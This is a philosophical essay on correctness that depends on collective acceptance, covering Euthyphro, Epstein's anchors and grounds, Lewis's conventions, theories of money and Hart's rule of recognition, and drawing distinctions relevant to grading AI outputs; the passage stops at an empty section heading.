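# Correctness that depends on collective acceptance, and what it means for grading AI

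## How acceptance can make something correct

Some things are correct only because a community accepts a rule that makes them correct. Such rules make a piece of paper money, a statute law, and a reply at dinner polite. Philosophers call many of these facts institutional facts. They hold because people accept rules that give things a status, such as being money, that their physical make-up alone would not give them. The difference from other kinds of correctness is easiest to see in grading. Suppose someone marks three answers. A pupil has added 48 and 37 and written 85. A guest who does not want a second helping has told her host, "No, thank you, it was delicious." A man who wants to make his sister Maria laugh has told her a joke about two fish in a tank, which is her favourite.

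All three deserve full marks, but they differ in whether people approve of the answer because it is correct or it is correct because people approve of it. People approve of the sum because it is correct. If every teacher in the country marked 85 wrong, 48 and 37 would still make 85, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* gives number as a typical case of a quality determined by something independent of human responses. The joke is good for Maria because she enjoys it. Her enjoyment constitutes its being a good joke for her, meaning that it makes this the case, whereas a teacher's tick beside the sum is only evidence that the sum is right. The guest's reply is harder to place. It is polite because people around there treat it as polite, and a community could treat refusing food as an insult. Yet a host who takes offence at the reply may be wrong about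 local manners, while Maria cannot be wrong in that way about what she finds funny.

The question comes from Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro* (available in English from Perseus, a digital library at Tufts University). Euthyphro is about to prosecute his own father over a man's death and is sure that this is the holy thing to do. Socrates asks him what holiness is, and Euthyphro eventually answers that it is whatever all the gods love. Socrates then asks whether the gods love the holy because it is holy, or whether it is holy because they love it. Euthyphro says they love it because it is holy. Socrates replies that Euthyphro has then described something that happens to holiness, that the gods love it, but hasn't explained what it is. Earlier in the dialogue, Socrates remarks that people soon settle disagreements about number by arithmetic and about weight by weighing, while disputes about right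 and wrong make them enemies.

Part of the difficulty is the word "because", which Socrates uses in two senses, according to S. Marc Cohen's *Socrates on the Definition of Piety*. "The gods love it because it is holy" gives the gods' reason for loving it. "It is holy because the gods love it" gives the condition under which the word "holy" applies. Socrates' own example is that a thing is carried because someone carries it, but nobody's reason for carrying it is that it is carried. Cohen takes the argument to show that if the gods are wise and approve of acts for good reasons, the features they respond to should define holiness, rather than their approval. The same applies to an expert grader who can say what was good about an answer. Cohen adds in a footnote that although my reason for loving something cannot be that I love it, it can be that other people do. Socrates' argument doesn't deal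 with that possibility, which is the normal case for manners, money and much else.

### The rule and the instance

The guest's reply is no longer puzzling once we ask about the general rule and the particular reply separately. Suppose a community accepts the rule that a guest may refuse more food if she thanks the cook. Only that acceptance makes it the rule, so at this level approval comes first. Given the rule, though, a particular reply (an instance) either meets it or fails it, whatever anyone thinks of that reply. A host who sulks has misjudged the instance, and everyone at the table might misjudge it together if they all misheard her. But if the community came to hear "No, thank you" as an insult, its members would have a new rule, and the reply would be rude by that rule.

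The philosopher Brian Epstein has drawn this distinction most carefully, in his book *The Ant Trap* (2015) and in the debate that followed. He calls the conditions that an instance must meet its grounds, and the facts that put those conditions in force their anchors. Francesco Guala, in *Epstein on Anchors and Grounds*, explains the two terms with a dollar bill named Billy. The rule, which comes in this form from John Searle's theory of institutions, is that a bill counts as money in the United States if the Bureau of Engraving and Printing has issued it. The ground of Billy's being money is that the Bureau issued it, and the anchor is that people collectively accept the rule. Nobody needs an opinion about Billy itself, which could lie forgotten in a drawer for thirty years and still be money.

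Epstein, in *Replies to Guala and Gallotti*, calls this account of his terms clear and accurate, though both men treat the condition about the Bureau as a simplification. He adds an example in which the anchors change while the grounds stay the same. Suppose a society's clergy decree which meat is kosher. The grounds for a cut's being kosher then include that it does not come from a pig and that the butcher slaughtered the animal in the prescribed way, and the anchors include the decree. If God's decree set the conditions instead, the anchor would be different, but the butcher would have to do the same things.

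To illustrate the distinction, Epstein (2019), in *Anchoring versus Grounding*, imagines a judge at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia trying Ratko Mladić. The defence might argue that Mladić never ordered the 1995 massacre at Srebrenica, which denies that he meets the conditions for being a war criminal. Or it might argue that ordering such a massacre is not a war crime, which disputes the conditions themselves. To answer the second argument, the judge has to ask what makes the conditions what they are. Epstein calls these factors anchors, and they include customary practice, past cases, statutes, treaties, jury decisions and administrative rules, among others. The judge can therefore face three questions about whether Mladić meets the conditions, what the conditions are, and what makes them the conditions. A person grading a polite reply or a citation can face the same three, but usually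 only the first comes up, because everyone takes the conditions for granted.

Philosophers disagree about how deep the distinction goes. Jonathan Schaffer holds that anchors are further grounds, so a full account of why Mladić is a war criminal would include the treaties as well as the massacre. Epstein answers that the same atrocities would make a man a war criminal even in a possible world that never had a Geneva Convention. Schaffer grants this but explains it differently. A practical distinction between the two inquiries is enough for grading, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Ontology* (2018) reports that Schaffer and two other critics, Sally Haslanger and Katherine Hawley, still accept one.

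One exchange in this debate does have practical consequences. Epstein thinks it makes sense to ask whether Genghis Khan was a war criminal. Guala splits this into two questions that can have different answers: whether Khan meets the conditions in force now, and whether his own society had any role like that of a war criminal. Similarly, a letter from 1890 may be stiff by today's standards of manners but exactly right by those of its day, so a grader has to decide which standards to apply.

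The claim that instances pass or fail whatever anyone thinks of them also has exceptions. In Muhammad Ali Khalidi's classification, which Epstein describes in the 2025 survey *Social Ontology*, a recession can happen even if nobody has any attitudes about recessions. Money exists only where people have attitudes towards money, but a particular note can be money without anyone having an attitude towards that note. A person is prime minister only if people treat that particular person as holding the office. Baseball may supply another exception. According to the philosopher Ásta, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, an umpire confers the property of being a strike on a particular pitch, so the call does more than report whether the pitch met a rule. Wherever a community gives someone this kind of power, that person's verdict on an instance can partly constitute its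 status.

Philosophers also disagree about what acceptance has to consist of. Searle thinks that collective acceptance of a rule anchors every institution. Epstein rejects this as a general account in *Replies to Hawley Mikkola and Hindriks*, and he points out elsewhere that the written record in the legal code helps to anchor a law. The safest interpretation of "collective acceptance" is a broad one, covering the attitudes and conduct by which a group, or the members it has authorised, treats a rule as the one that applies. These attitudes and conduct may be quite different for banknotes than for table manners.

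### Conventions, and rules that create a game

Sometimes people come to share a rule without anybody deciding on it. The classic account is that of David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), and one of his examples is driving. Several people use the same winding two-lane roads. It matters little to any of them whether they keep to the left or the right, provided that the others do the same. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) gives the payoffs for Lewis's basic game, in which two players each receive 1 if their choices match and 0 if they do not. For two drivers who meet head on, it looks like this:

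| | Second driver keeps left | Second driver keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **First driver keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **First driver keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The two cells with payoffs of 1 are equilibria, which means that neither driver could do better by switching sides alone. The payoffs are the same in both, so each driver chooses a side based on what they expect the other to do, which they have learned from seeing people drive. Each person who keeps right gives others a little more reason to expect it next time, so the pattern tends to continue once it exists.

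Under Lewis's first definition, a regularity in how members of a population behave in a recurring situation is a convention if everyone conforms to it, everyone expects everyone else to conform, and everyone prefers to conform if the others do, because they need to coordinate. His fuller version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) quotes, also requires an alternative regularity that people would want everyone to follow if nearly everyone already did. All this must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

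Lewis thinks drivers keep right because they expect other drivers to, and that the threat of a police fine makes no important difference. If he expected the other cars to be on the left, he would drive there too, with or without a highway patrol. Fines are unnecessary when they support the convention, because drivers would follow it anyway, and they are too weak to matter when they conflict with it. Sweden drove on the left until 1967, and Swedish drivers who did so before then were making no mistake. In terms of anchors and grounds, the drivers' shared conduct and expectations put the rule in force, and the position of a given car determines whether its driver is on the correct side. A lone motorist on the left of an American road is on the wrong side even if he is sure that he is not.

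Critics have challenged almost every clause of Lewis's definition of convention, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects their examples. Margaret Gilbert describes a social circle with a convention of sending a thank-you note after a dinner party, though hardly anyone still sends one. Lewis has to deny that this is a convention, because too few people conform. Tyler Burge argues that an isolated people who believe theirs is the only possible language still speak it by convention, so the participants need not know of any alternative. Wayne Davis doubts that conventions of fashion solve a coordination problem, because most people do not much care how others dress. These objections seem strong against Lewis's definition as an account of everything that people call conventional. They are much weaker against it as an account of driving and other cases where several arrangements would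 work and people mainly want to match one another. Table manners fit the definition only in part, because breaking them usually brings disapproval, which makes them social norms as well.

The rules of chess differ from the rule about which side of the road to drive on because they create the activity they govern. Searle calls such rules constitutive. People could drive before there was any rule about sides, and someone who breaks the rule is still driving, if dangerously. But nobody could castle before there were rules of chess, because moving a king and a rook in that way counts as castling only under those rules. A player who slides a bishop along a row has made no chess move, not even a poor one. Constitutive rules can be arbitrary too, since bishops might have moved some other way, but players had no earlier problem of how to move bishops that needed a common solution. For someone checking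 an answer, the difference is often small. Whether a move is legal and whether a car is on the correct side both depend on how an accepted rule applies to a particular case, and one person's opinion doesn't settle either question.

### Grading the outputs of AI systems

The simplest way to grade an AI system's outputs is with an answer key. Someone writes down the right answers beforehand, and a program or a person checks for a match, which suits sums and multiple-choice questions. Where many different answers could be good, developers often ask human raters to score a reply or pick the better of two. For work in medicine or law, they may convene a panel of experts, who usually mark against written criteria. Increasingly, developers use a model judge, a second language model that reads the output and scores it under instructions. Each method can grade more than one kind of correctness. An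 answer key can contain 85 as the answer to a sum, or the approved punctuation of a citation. A rater who prefers one reply to another may be reporting what she likes or judging what other people would consider polite, and her recorded score would look the same in both cases.

Grading by convention differs from grading by taste. A task is convention-dependent if a rule that some community accepts determines the correct output, and taste-dependent if a person's own response determines which output is good for that person. If Maria dislikes a joke that nine other people enjoy, the joke is still not a good one for her, and averaging her rating with theirs loses what the grader meant to measure. If one rater in ten calls the guest's reply rude, that rater may be mistaken or may come from a community with a different rule, and the grader needs some knowledge of the rules to tell which.

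AI systems might also change the conventions by which people grade them. A chatbot that writes many polite replies, for example, could affect what counts as polite. People learn what to expect from the examples they see, and on Lewis's account those expectations help keep a convention in force. If enough of the examples come from machines, and people start to follow them and expect others to do the same, the same reply that broke the old convention could satisfy the new one. This could not happen in arithmetic, where a chatbot that told a billion people that 48 plus 37 is 86 would only spread an error.

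## Money, and whether everyone can be wrong about it

A whole community can be wrong about the answer to an arithmetic problem, but it is less obvious that its members could all be wrong about what their money is, because it seems to be money only because they accept it as money. The debate has centred on John Searle's theory of institutions, in which money is a main example.

### From paper to dollar

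The philosopher Louis Larue (2022), in *John Searle's ontology of money, and its critics*, sets out Searle's theory in stages, which a one-dollar bill can illustrate. Physically the bill is paper with ink on it, and a dog looking at it sees nothing more. The first thing people add is collective intentionality, Searle's term for the ability to intend things together. Two friends out for a walk may move exactly like two strangers who are walking side by side for their own reasons, but each friend takes her own walking to be part of something they are doing together. Searle thinks this is a basic biological capacity, which wolves chasing a sheep also have, and that no number of individual intentions adds up to a collective one.

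People also assign functions to things. Searle holds that nothing has a function by nature. Hearts pump blood, but pumping is their function only because we value life and so regard it as what hearts are for. A hammer can perform the function we give it because of its shape and weight, but nothing about a dollar bill's shape or material would let it serve as payment. Searle compares the bill to a wall that a tribe builds around its territory. The wall decays into a line of stones that anyone could step over, but the tribe and its neighbours still treat the line as the boundary. The stones work as a barrier only because people recognise their status as a boundary. Searle calls this a status function, and being a means of payment is another example.

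Searle summarises the idea in the formula "X counts as Y in C". For the dollar, X is a bill issued by the Bureau of Engraving and Printing, Y is money, and C is the United States. This status carries what he calls deontic powers, which are rights, duties and permissions. The holder may use the bill to buy things and to pay debts and taxes. Without such powers, the bill could not work as a means of payment, whatever people called it. The powers depend on other institutions, including the Treasury and the Federal Reserve.

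Searle wanted to explain how money can exist only because people think it does, while statements about it are still plainly true or false. He separates two senses of "subjective". A thing is subjective in its existence if, like a pain and unlike a mountain, it could not exist without somebody's experiences or attitudes. A judgement is subjective if its truth depends on personal attitudes, so "gold is more beautiful than copper" is subjective and "copper is cheaper than gold" is not. Money is subjective in its existence, but the judgement that a certain bill is a dollar is objective. The same is true of prices, which would not exist without people but which anyone can look up.

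Muhammad Ali Khalidi (2015), in *Three Kinds of Social Kinds*, doubts Searle's view that there can be objective facts about something whose existence is subjective. He compares money with Sherlock Holmes, whose existence is subjective. Khalidi thinks there are no objective facts about Holmes, only claims that do or do not fit Conan Doyle's stories. But the comparison may help Searle more than it hurts him, because if someone says that Holmes lived at 221A Baker Street, anyone can check the books and see that this is wrong.

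### The argument that a community cannot be wrong

Amie Thomasson (2003), in *Realism and Human Kinds*, starts from Searle's theory and argues that a community has a special protection against error about its own institutions. Applied to dollar bills, the argument goes like this:

1. Something is money if and only if it meets some set of conditions such that the community accepts that whatever meets them is money.
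2. The community accepts that any bill the Bureau has issued is money.
3. By premise 1, any bill the Bureau has issued is therefore money.
4. So what the community accepts in premise 2 is true, and could not turn out false as long as the community accepts it.

Thomasson states the first premise for institutional kinds in general. If K is the kind, C a set of conditions, and A stands for "the community accepts that", it reads:

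K(x) ↔ ∃C [A(∀y (C(y) → K(y))) ∧ C(x)]

It follows that, for every set of conditions C:

A(∀y (C(y) → K(y))) → ∀x (C(x) → K(x))

This result depends only on the right-to-left direction of the premise, that something is money if it meets the accepted conditions. The left-to-right direction is that there is no money without accepted conditions. So a community that has money must accept at least one correct condition for being money, and cannot be completely ignorant of what makes something money. By contrast, everything people believe about the nature of gold could turn out to be false, because being gold does not depend on what anybody accepts.

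This conclusion covers only the conditions that the community accepts as sufficient. Everyone can still be wrong about what money requires, for instance if they all believe that a bill is money only if there is gold behind it. Francesco Franda's *Social Kinds, Social Objects, and Vague Boundaries* reports that Searle allows for this mistake. People may also be unaware that their own acceptance creates the institution, for instance if they think that God made their king the king. Only the group whose acceptance creates the institution is protected from error, and only as a group. A particular member may not know the conditions, and a foreigner can be as wrong about another society's money as about its rocks. The protection also lasts only as long as the acceptance does. If a society gives up cowry shells for gold, the shells stop being money, and later generations can be wrong about whether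 they ever were.

### Forged dollars and bank balances

Thomasson's argument concerns the rule, so people can still be wrong about particular notes. In *The Construction of Social Reality*, Smith and Searle (2003) disagree about a case in which a forger has flooded Albania with fake US dollars. People there treat the notes as dollars, but an American bank would refuse them. Barry Smith, a philosopher who works on the classification of social objects, concludes that what a note really is takes priority over what people count it as, which he thinks is a problem for Searle's formula. Searle replies that a real dollar is real because it meets the criteria by which people count some things as dollars, and that those criteria override a mistaken local practice.

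Searle seems to have the stronger argument here. In Epstein's terms, the anchors are in place but the Albanian notes lack the grounds. They are not dollars even if nobody ever discovers the forgery, because the condition for being a dollar is about where a note came from, not what anyone believes about that note. People can also make the opposite mistake and take a genuine bill, like Guala's Billy, for a forgery. Someone checking a note therefore learns little by asking the people who have handled it. She needs to know who printed it, and the paper and serial number are evidence of that.

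Searle had written that money always needs some physical form, even if it is only "a blip on a computer disk". Smith's second objection is that nobody can buy anything with the blip. He argues that it only records money, as an IOU records a debt, and that debts and property can exist without any record. He imagines a painting found in the Lucca family's cellars ninety years after its owner met the family's representatives. An investigation establishes that the painting belongs to the family. If it is theirs now, it was also theirs during the ninety years when no document showed it. A bank balance likewise seems to be a status (the Y in Searle's formula) that no physical object (the X) has.

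Searle conceded that computer records and credit cards only represent money, but he denied that his theory required a lasting physical object. Someone who makes a promise on Tuesday still has an obligation on Wednesday, after the sound of the words is gone, and a corporation may have no physical form. Larue reports that Searle later wrote that having a thousand dollars is a matter of having certain deontic powers, such as the power to buy things and settle debts.

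Larue thinks Searle gave in too quickly. He argues that banks keep their records on physical machines, and that if every bank lost all its records, the money would be gone, as some people's bitcoins were when the MtGox exchange crashed. Critics object that making a hundred copies of a bank record does not multiply the balance by a hundred. Larue answers that people sign two or three copies of an employment contract and still create only one job. That example supports Smith's view at least as well, since the job appears to be separate from the copies that record it. The disagreement affects how one would check a balance. If the record only represents the balance, it is evidence, and a customer may be able to show that it is wrong because the bank failed to enter a deposit. It is hard to see how the record could be wrong in that way if it is the balance itself.

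### A recession that nobody has a concept of

Thomasson's first premise is about institutional kinds such as money. It does not cover recessions, which, as we have seen, need no attitudes towards recessions, so a whole country can be ignorant of the one it is in. Thomasson used this example against Searle, who came to accept it by 2010 but described recessions as "systematic fallouts" of other social facts that do depend on people's attitudes towards them. The classification by Khalidi that Epstein describes builds on her point, and it rests on two questions:

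| Must people have attitudes towards the kind? | Must they have attitudes towards each instance? | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | recession, racism |
| Yes | No | money, war |
| Yes | Yes | permanent resident, prime minister |

Franda objects that the recession argument confuses a particular downturn with the kind it belongs to. The downturn happens whatever people think, but on his view people decide what separates a recession from a bad year, and the boundary is vague. He may be right about the definition, but the community can still be wrong about whether there is a recession, because once there is a definition, an economy can meet it without anyone noticing.

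Khalidi thinks everyone can also be wrong about cases in the middle row of the table. A border skirmish might drag on until it is a war, although neither country regards it as one. A declared war in which nobody fires a shot may not be a war. Searle once claimed that if a cocktail party in Paris got out of hand and left more casualties than the Battle of Austerlitz, it would still be a cocktail party, because part of being a war is that people think it is one. Khalidi replies that a judge or a sociologist could correctly conclude that it was a brawl, even if all the guests insisted otherwise. He applies the same reasoning to money. People could hardly use ice as money in a warm country, or a radioactive isotope that decays within moments, or a rock the size of the moon. In the last row, by contrast, what the relevant officials say usually settles the particular case.

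### Money is whatever does money's work

If physical facts limit what can be money, perhaps something is money because of the functions it performs, and acceptance matters only because it helps. Francesco Guala holds this view, which is common among economists. The functions are to serve as a medium of exchange, a store of value and a unit of account in which people state prices. Guala argues that cigarettes can perform them in some circumstances without anyone accepting a rule about who issues them. In prisons that ban cash, inmates have paid one another in cigarettes, postage stamps and packets of ramen. In an earlier paper, *Infallibilism and Human Kinds* (2010), Guala argued that collective intentionality does not imply that a community is infallible, and that communities can be wrong about money in particular.

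The prison economy challenges Thomasson's premise from left to right, because it seems to have money without any accepted conditions for being money. Other cases challenge the premise from right to left, because people accept something as money that seems not to be money. David Dick (2024), in *How Many People Does It Take to Make a Dollar?*, takes one such case from Guala, in which people carry coins and call them money but do all their trading with shells, which they call shells. Guala concludes that the shells are money and the coins are just copper. In Dick's own case, he and his wife decide that jellybeans are money, with one red jellybean worth twenty green ones, but never trade, save or count in them. If attitudes alone made something money, the jellybeans would be as real a currency as the dollar, which Dick finds absurd.

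Searle can avoid the jellybean problem, since he sometimes describes people's attitudes as necessary for money but not sufficient. But he then gives up the claim that they are sufficient, which is the half of the premise that protects the community from error. If acceptance is not enough to make something money, a community can accept a condition as sufficient for being money and be wrong.

The prison case is easier for Thomasson to answer. She says in a footnote that a community's acceptance may consist in a practice of treating certain things in a certain way, without any explicit principle. Inmates who take cigarettes as payment would then already accept them as money in the relevant sense. This is a reasonable reading, but the protection from error now applies to what people do. If every inmate sincerely said that cigarettes were not money, they could all be mistaken about their own practice.

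Guala distinguishes a particular currency from money in general, which removes much of the remaining conflict. A bill is a dollar because the Bureau issued it, but that cannot be what makes something money, because euros are money and the Bureau does not issue them. Roman sestertii and dollars are both money because they have served the same function. Thomasson's argument is convincing about the dollar, since Americans could hardly discover that the bills they accept as dollars had never been dollars. It is much less convincing about money in general, because a community could go on calling its coins money after it had stopped trading with them. Conversely, the forged notes in Albania are never dollars, but they function as money as long as people accept them in payment.

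Defining money by what it does also has problems. *Money and Mental Contents* argues that a functional definition would misidentify money, and Dick thinks that money requires both the right attitudes and the right use, though two people are enough to supply them. It is also unclear how well something must do money's job to count as money. Larue reports that J. P. Smit, Filip Buekens and Stan du Plessis deny that Bitcoin is money on the grounds that people mostly hold it to speculate. He points out that people speculate in dollars and euros too, and that no currency does all its jobs well for everyone all the time. He concludes that we should not confuse what money is with how successful it is.

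### Can there be money without collective intentions?

Smit, Buekens and du Plessis think that incentives can explain everything Searle uses collective intentionality to explain. They propose replacing "X counts as Y in C" with "S is incentivized to act in manner Z towards X". A traffic light, for example, is something that drivers have an incentive to stop at when it is red. Dick describes how tins of mackerel could become money on this account. One person notices that the tins keep well and that many people like them, so she acquires some to trade rather than eat. Others copy her or have the same idea, and each new trader gives the rest a stronger reason to take tins. Nobody has to decide anything together. The incentive has to exist before anyone can notice it, so people can have money before they realise it.

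Frank Hindriks and Guala offer another rival account, which develops Lewis's idea of convention and treats institutions as rules in equilibrium. Larue illustrates this with two tribes that share two hunting grounds and do badly if they hunt in the same place at the same time. They can avoid this by following a signal, such as letting whichever tribe reaches a ground first hunt there. This rule is stable because neither tribe gains by ignoring it as long as the other follows it. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium, because each side's best choice depends on a signal that both can observe.

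Money solves a problem with barter, which requires two people who each want what the other has. A baker who wants shoes has to find a shoemaker who wants bread. If everyone takes shells, the baker can sell bread to anybody and pay the shoemaker in shells. Each person accepts shells because they expect others to accept them later. This still gives people limited protection from error, because if everyone expects everyone else to take shells, and acts on that expectation, the expectation is correct. But it is only an expectation about how other people will behave, so people could still be wrong about why shells are money, or whether they are money at all.

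According to Larue, Searle replies that an equilibrium is neither sufficient nor necessary for an institution. Rowers who settle into a common pace are in equilibrium but have not created an institution, and federal institutions in the United States create and enforce property rights without needing a game-theoretic equilibrium. The rowing example is somewhat persuasive, because keeping time with other rowers gives nobody a new right or duty, while holding a dollar does. The property example is weaker, because judges and police officers also act on what they expect of one another, so their conduct could be part of an equilibrium. Larue adds that explaining how an institution arose does not establish what it is, and he doubts that anyone could explain slavery by the benefits of cooperation.

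### What people count as money

Philosophers on both sides appeal to what seems obvious about shells and coins. *Money on My Mind* (Guala, Noyes and Keil, 2025) reports what ordinary people say about such cases. Their answers are direct evidence about money if, as some philosophers hold, people's classifications help to make institutional facts what they are. If money is instead whatever performs money's functions, the answers are evidence only about the concept of money. The paper leaves open which view is right.

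In the first of their four studies, 195 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, read about "post-America", where a virus has destroyed the government and the Treasury, and the survivors trade with cigarettes or, in another version, with shells. Participants rated the statement "This is money" from 1 (totally disagree) to 6 (totally agree). The average was 4.48 for whichever object the survivors were using and 1.62 for the one they were not. Old dollar bills averaged 3.75, but most answers were at the extremes, with 37 percent of participants giving the bills a 6 and 28 percent giving them a 1. The same participants gave the bills an average of only 1.57 for "This counts as money in post-America". So many of them distinguished being money from counting as money in a certain place, which fits poorly with Searle's formula as a description of how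 people talk.

Participants might have rated the old bills highly because they were familiar with dollars, so the second study, with 206 people, used an invented island. Its money, "kayan", consisted of X-shaped metal objects until the islanders switched to shells. The results were similar, with average ratings of 4.32 for the shells and 3.68 for the abandoned objects. Across the two studies, about 40 percent of participants judged only by an object's current status, 30 percent also gave weight to its original purpose, and 25 percent judged by original purpose alone. Having studied economics made no detectable difference.

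Both stories left it unclear whether cigarettes and shells qualified because people used them or because people recognised them as money. Study 3 separated the two. Each of 198 participants read about eight objects, covering every combination of three features: whether someone had originally made the object to be a means of payment, whether people now traded with it, and whether local norms and the government stipulated that it was a means of payment. One of the eight was a 500-dollar bill with a portrait of William McKinley, which the description presented as money from the 1930s that had lost both its recognition and its use. Participants rated each object from 1 ("definitely not" money) to 6 ("definitely" money). These are the averages for objects with one or two of the features:

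| Made to be money | Used in trade | Recognised | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | 3.07 |
| No | Yes | No | 3.17 |
| No | No | Yes | 3.86 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 4.17 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 5.09 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 5.15 |

Recognition raised ratings the most, by 2.03 points on average, compared with 1.22 for use and 1.14 for original purpose. It was also the only feature that alone took an object's rating past the midpoint of 3.5. But none of the three was necessary, since any two together were enough. Participants also disagreed in a way the averages don't show. Guala and colleagues grouped them by their patterns of answers and found that 42 percent treated use in trade as enough to make something money, while 58 percent did not.

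These results slightly favour Searle's account of the ordinary concept over Guala's. The average of 3.86 for recognition alone is not high, and it suggests that people would also be divided about Guala's copper coins. The participants were also American internet users judging brief descriptions, rather than people with goods to sell.

The fourth study looked at why original purpose matters to people. First, 195 participants each named three properties of money and then repeated a shorter version of the first study, with similar results. "Medium of exchange" came up 75 times, "paper" 68 times and "green" 54 times. Two further groups, of 195 and 188 people, judged the twenty most common properties. They tended to explain social properties, such as being a medium of exchange, by the community's current rules and practices, and material properties, such as being green, by the decisions of whoever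 made the money. They also considered the social properties more central to money. People may disagree about obsolete banknotes because the notes have lost the properties that matter most, yet nobody can explain why they exist or look as they do without mentioning money.

The ratings in Study 3 cannot show whether people cared about recognition by local norms or by the government, because each object had either both or neither. This matters for Searle's example of the dollar. In Somalia, local recognition of money continued without the government's. The central bank stopped working when the government collapsed in 1991, but people went on paying with its shilling notes. Businessmen and armed factions later had more notes printed abroad, with no working central bank to authorise them, and these circulated as well.

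Under the old rule, that notes issued by the central bank are money, the new notes were forgeries. But a Somali trader who knew where the new notes came from, and took them because everyone else did, was following a different rule, as were his customers. Their rule no longer required a central bank to have issued the note, so he had not misapplied the old one. The people in Smith's Albania, by contrast, were trying to follow a rule about American dollars, and an American bank could have shown them that they had misapplied it.

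## Legal validity and rulings that are final but mistaken

The Somali shilling survived because traders kept accepting it, but a statute depends much less on what the public thinks of it. Most people have never read the statutes that bind them and could not explain what makes them law. Statutes are law because they meet a standard that judges and other officials accept for identifying law. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this standard the rule of recognition and explained it in *The Concept of Law* (1961), mainly in the chapter "The Foundations of a Legal System." Officials' verdicts on particular cases also bind people even when the verdicts are wrong, so law is a good place to ask what a verdict can and cannot make true.

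### From a by-law to the rule of recognition

Suppose someone doubts that a by-law of Oxfordshire County Council is valid. Hart answers by going up a chain:

1. The by-law is valid because the council made it under powers, and by a procedure, that the Minister of Health had set out in a statutory order.
2. The order is valid because a statute empowered the minister to make such orders.
3. The statute is valid because the Queen in Parliament enacted it, which normally means that both Houses passed it and the Queen gave her assent.
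4. What the Queen in Parliament enacts is law because courts and officials in England use that rule to identify the law.

The chain of rules stops there, since no further rule sets conditions for the rule about Parliament. Parliament could not supply such a rule by passing a statute that declared its own enactments to be law, because that statute would be law only if the rule about Parliament already existed. Calling a rule valid means it passes the tests in the rule of recognition, so the rule of recognition is neither valid nor invalid. Hart compares it to the metal bar in Paris that served as the standard metre. People could measure a table against the bar, but it made no sense to ask whether the bar was correct. People can still ask whether English officials use the rule about Parliament, which is a question of fact, and whether it is a good rule. In Epstein's terms, the officials' practice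 anchors the rule, and Parliament's enactment of a particular statute grounds the fact that the statute is law.

Most legal systems use several criteria of legal validity and rank them. In England a statute overrides a judicial precedent, but precedents get their status from the rule of recognition rather than from Parliament. The rule recognizes them as a separate source of law that ranks below statutes.

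Hart thinks a legal system needs the public to generally obey the valid rules, for whatever reason, and officials to accept the rule of recognition as a shared standard. A taxpayer who pays only because she fears prison does all she has to do. But a judge must treat the rule's criteria for valid law as binding on every judge and criticise colleagues who depart from them. If each judge followed a private habit, courts would soon issue contradictory orders and there would be no single body of law. Hart admits that a society in which only officials accepted the criteria might be "deplorably sheeplike", but he sees no reason to deny that it would have law.

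The whole public could therefore be wrong about the law. Thomasson's protection from error applies only to the officials, and only to the criteria they accept. Officials can still overlook or misread a statute. A statute can be valid even if everybody ignores it, unless the legal system has a rule that disused laws lapse.

The notes to the third edition of Hart's book discuss a circularity in how law and officials are defined. Law depends on the practice of officials, but a person seems to be an official only because the law makes them one. One possible solution is to identify officials by how people treat them. If people regularly take their disputes to certain individuals and follow their decisions, those individuals are acting as judges before anyone consults a rule about appointments.

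### The scorer who can be wrong

In the following chapter, *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, Hart uses a game to explain how a court's decision can be final and still be wrong. He is replying to some lawyers who have concluded that the law is whatever the courts say it is, because nobody can appeal against the highest court and saying that it was wrong changes nobody's rights.

At first the players keep score themselves. A player who announces the score is applying the scoring rule as well as she can. Then, to settle disputes quickly, they appoint a scorer whose rulings are final. The scorer has a duty to apply the same scoring rule, but only his rulings now count towards the result. He may be drunk, dishonest or mistaken, and credit a run to a batsman who never moved. The players could allow appeals, but the final appeal would still be decided by someone who can make mistakes.

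Hart contrasts this with a game he calls "scorer's discretion", whose only scoring rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses to say. This scorer cannot make a mistake because there is nothing for him to get right. A player who says "We're ahead" can only be predicting what he will announce, whereas in the ordinary game she is applying the same rule that he is supposed to apply. "The score is what the scorer says it is" is true of both games, but in the ordinary one it means only that the scorer's ruling is the one to use.

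Suppose a cricket side makes 150 runs but the scorer records 151. The scorer's ruling makes 151 the official score, which may decide the match, but the correct total under the scoring rule is still 150. The same distinction applies to Ásta's example of a baseball umpire. "It was a strike" can mean that the pitch counts as a strike in the game, which the umpire's call settles, or that it met the rulebook's conditions for a strike, which the call doesn't settle.

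A grader therefore has to know whether a question is about the official result or about whether the rule was applied correctly. If someone asks an AI system who won the match, the official result is the right answer. If they ask whether the scorer applied the rule properly, a grader whose answer key contains only the official result will mark a correct reply wrong. The same distinction applies to graders' own verdicts. An expert panel's verdict may be final for a benchmark, but the panel can still have misjudged a reply under its own written criteria.

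A game of cricket is still cricket after a few bad rulings. But if the scorer ignores the scoring rule most of the time and the players accept this, they are playing a different game, "scorer's discretion". Similarly, if judges jointly stopped treating Acts of Parliament as binding and people accepted this, the legal system would have changed. Hart denies that we can infer anything about the current system from this possibility. Everyone could start breaking their promises, but that is no reason to think that promises are not binding today.

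Unlike a scorer's decisions, a court's decisions serve as precedents for later courts. A scorer who wrongly credits a run on Monday does not change what counts as a run on Tuesday. When a supreme court misreads a statute, lower courts may have to follow the misreading from then on. The decision was wrong under the law as it stood, but it makes the same answer correct in later cases. Anyone grading answers to legal questions therefore needs to know the date each answer is about.

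Courts also have real choices to make because rules have what Hart calls open texture, meaning they apply clearly in central cases and doubtfully at the edges. *The Concept of Law* leaves judges some discretion at the edges, but *Hart on Judicial Discretion* stresses that this does not turn their work into scorer's discretion. Shaw's *H. L. A. Hart's Lost Essay* describes an earlier piece, from 1956, in which Hart placed discretion between choosing arbitrarily and mechanically applying a rule. A judge who uses discretion has to give reasons and stay within limits, so others can criticise a poor choice even where the rule does not single out one correct answer.

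### When judges disagree about what counts as law

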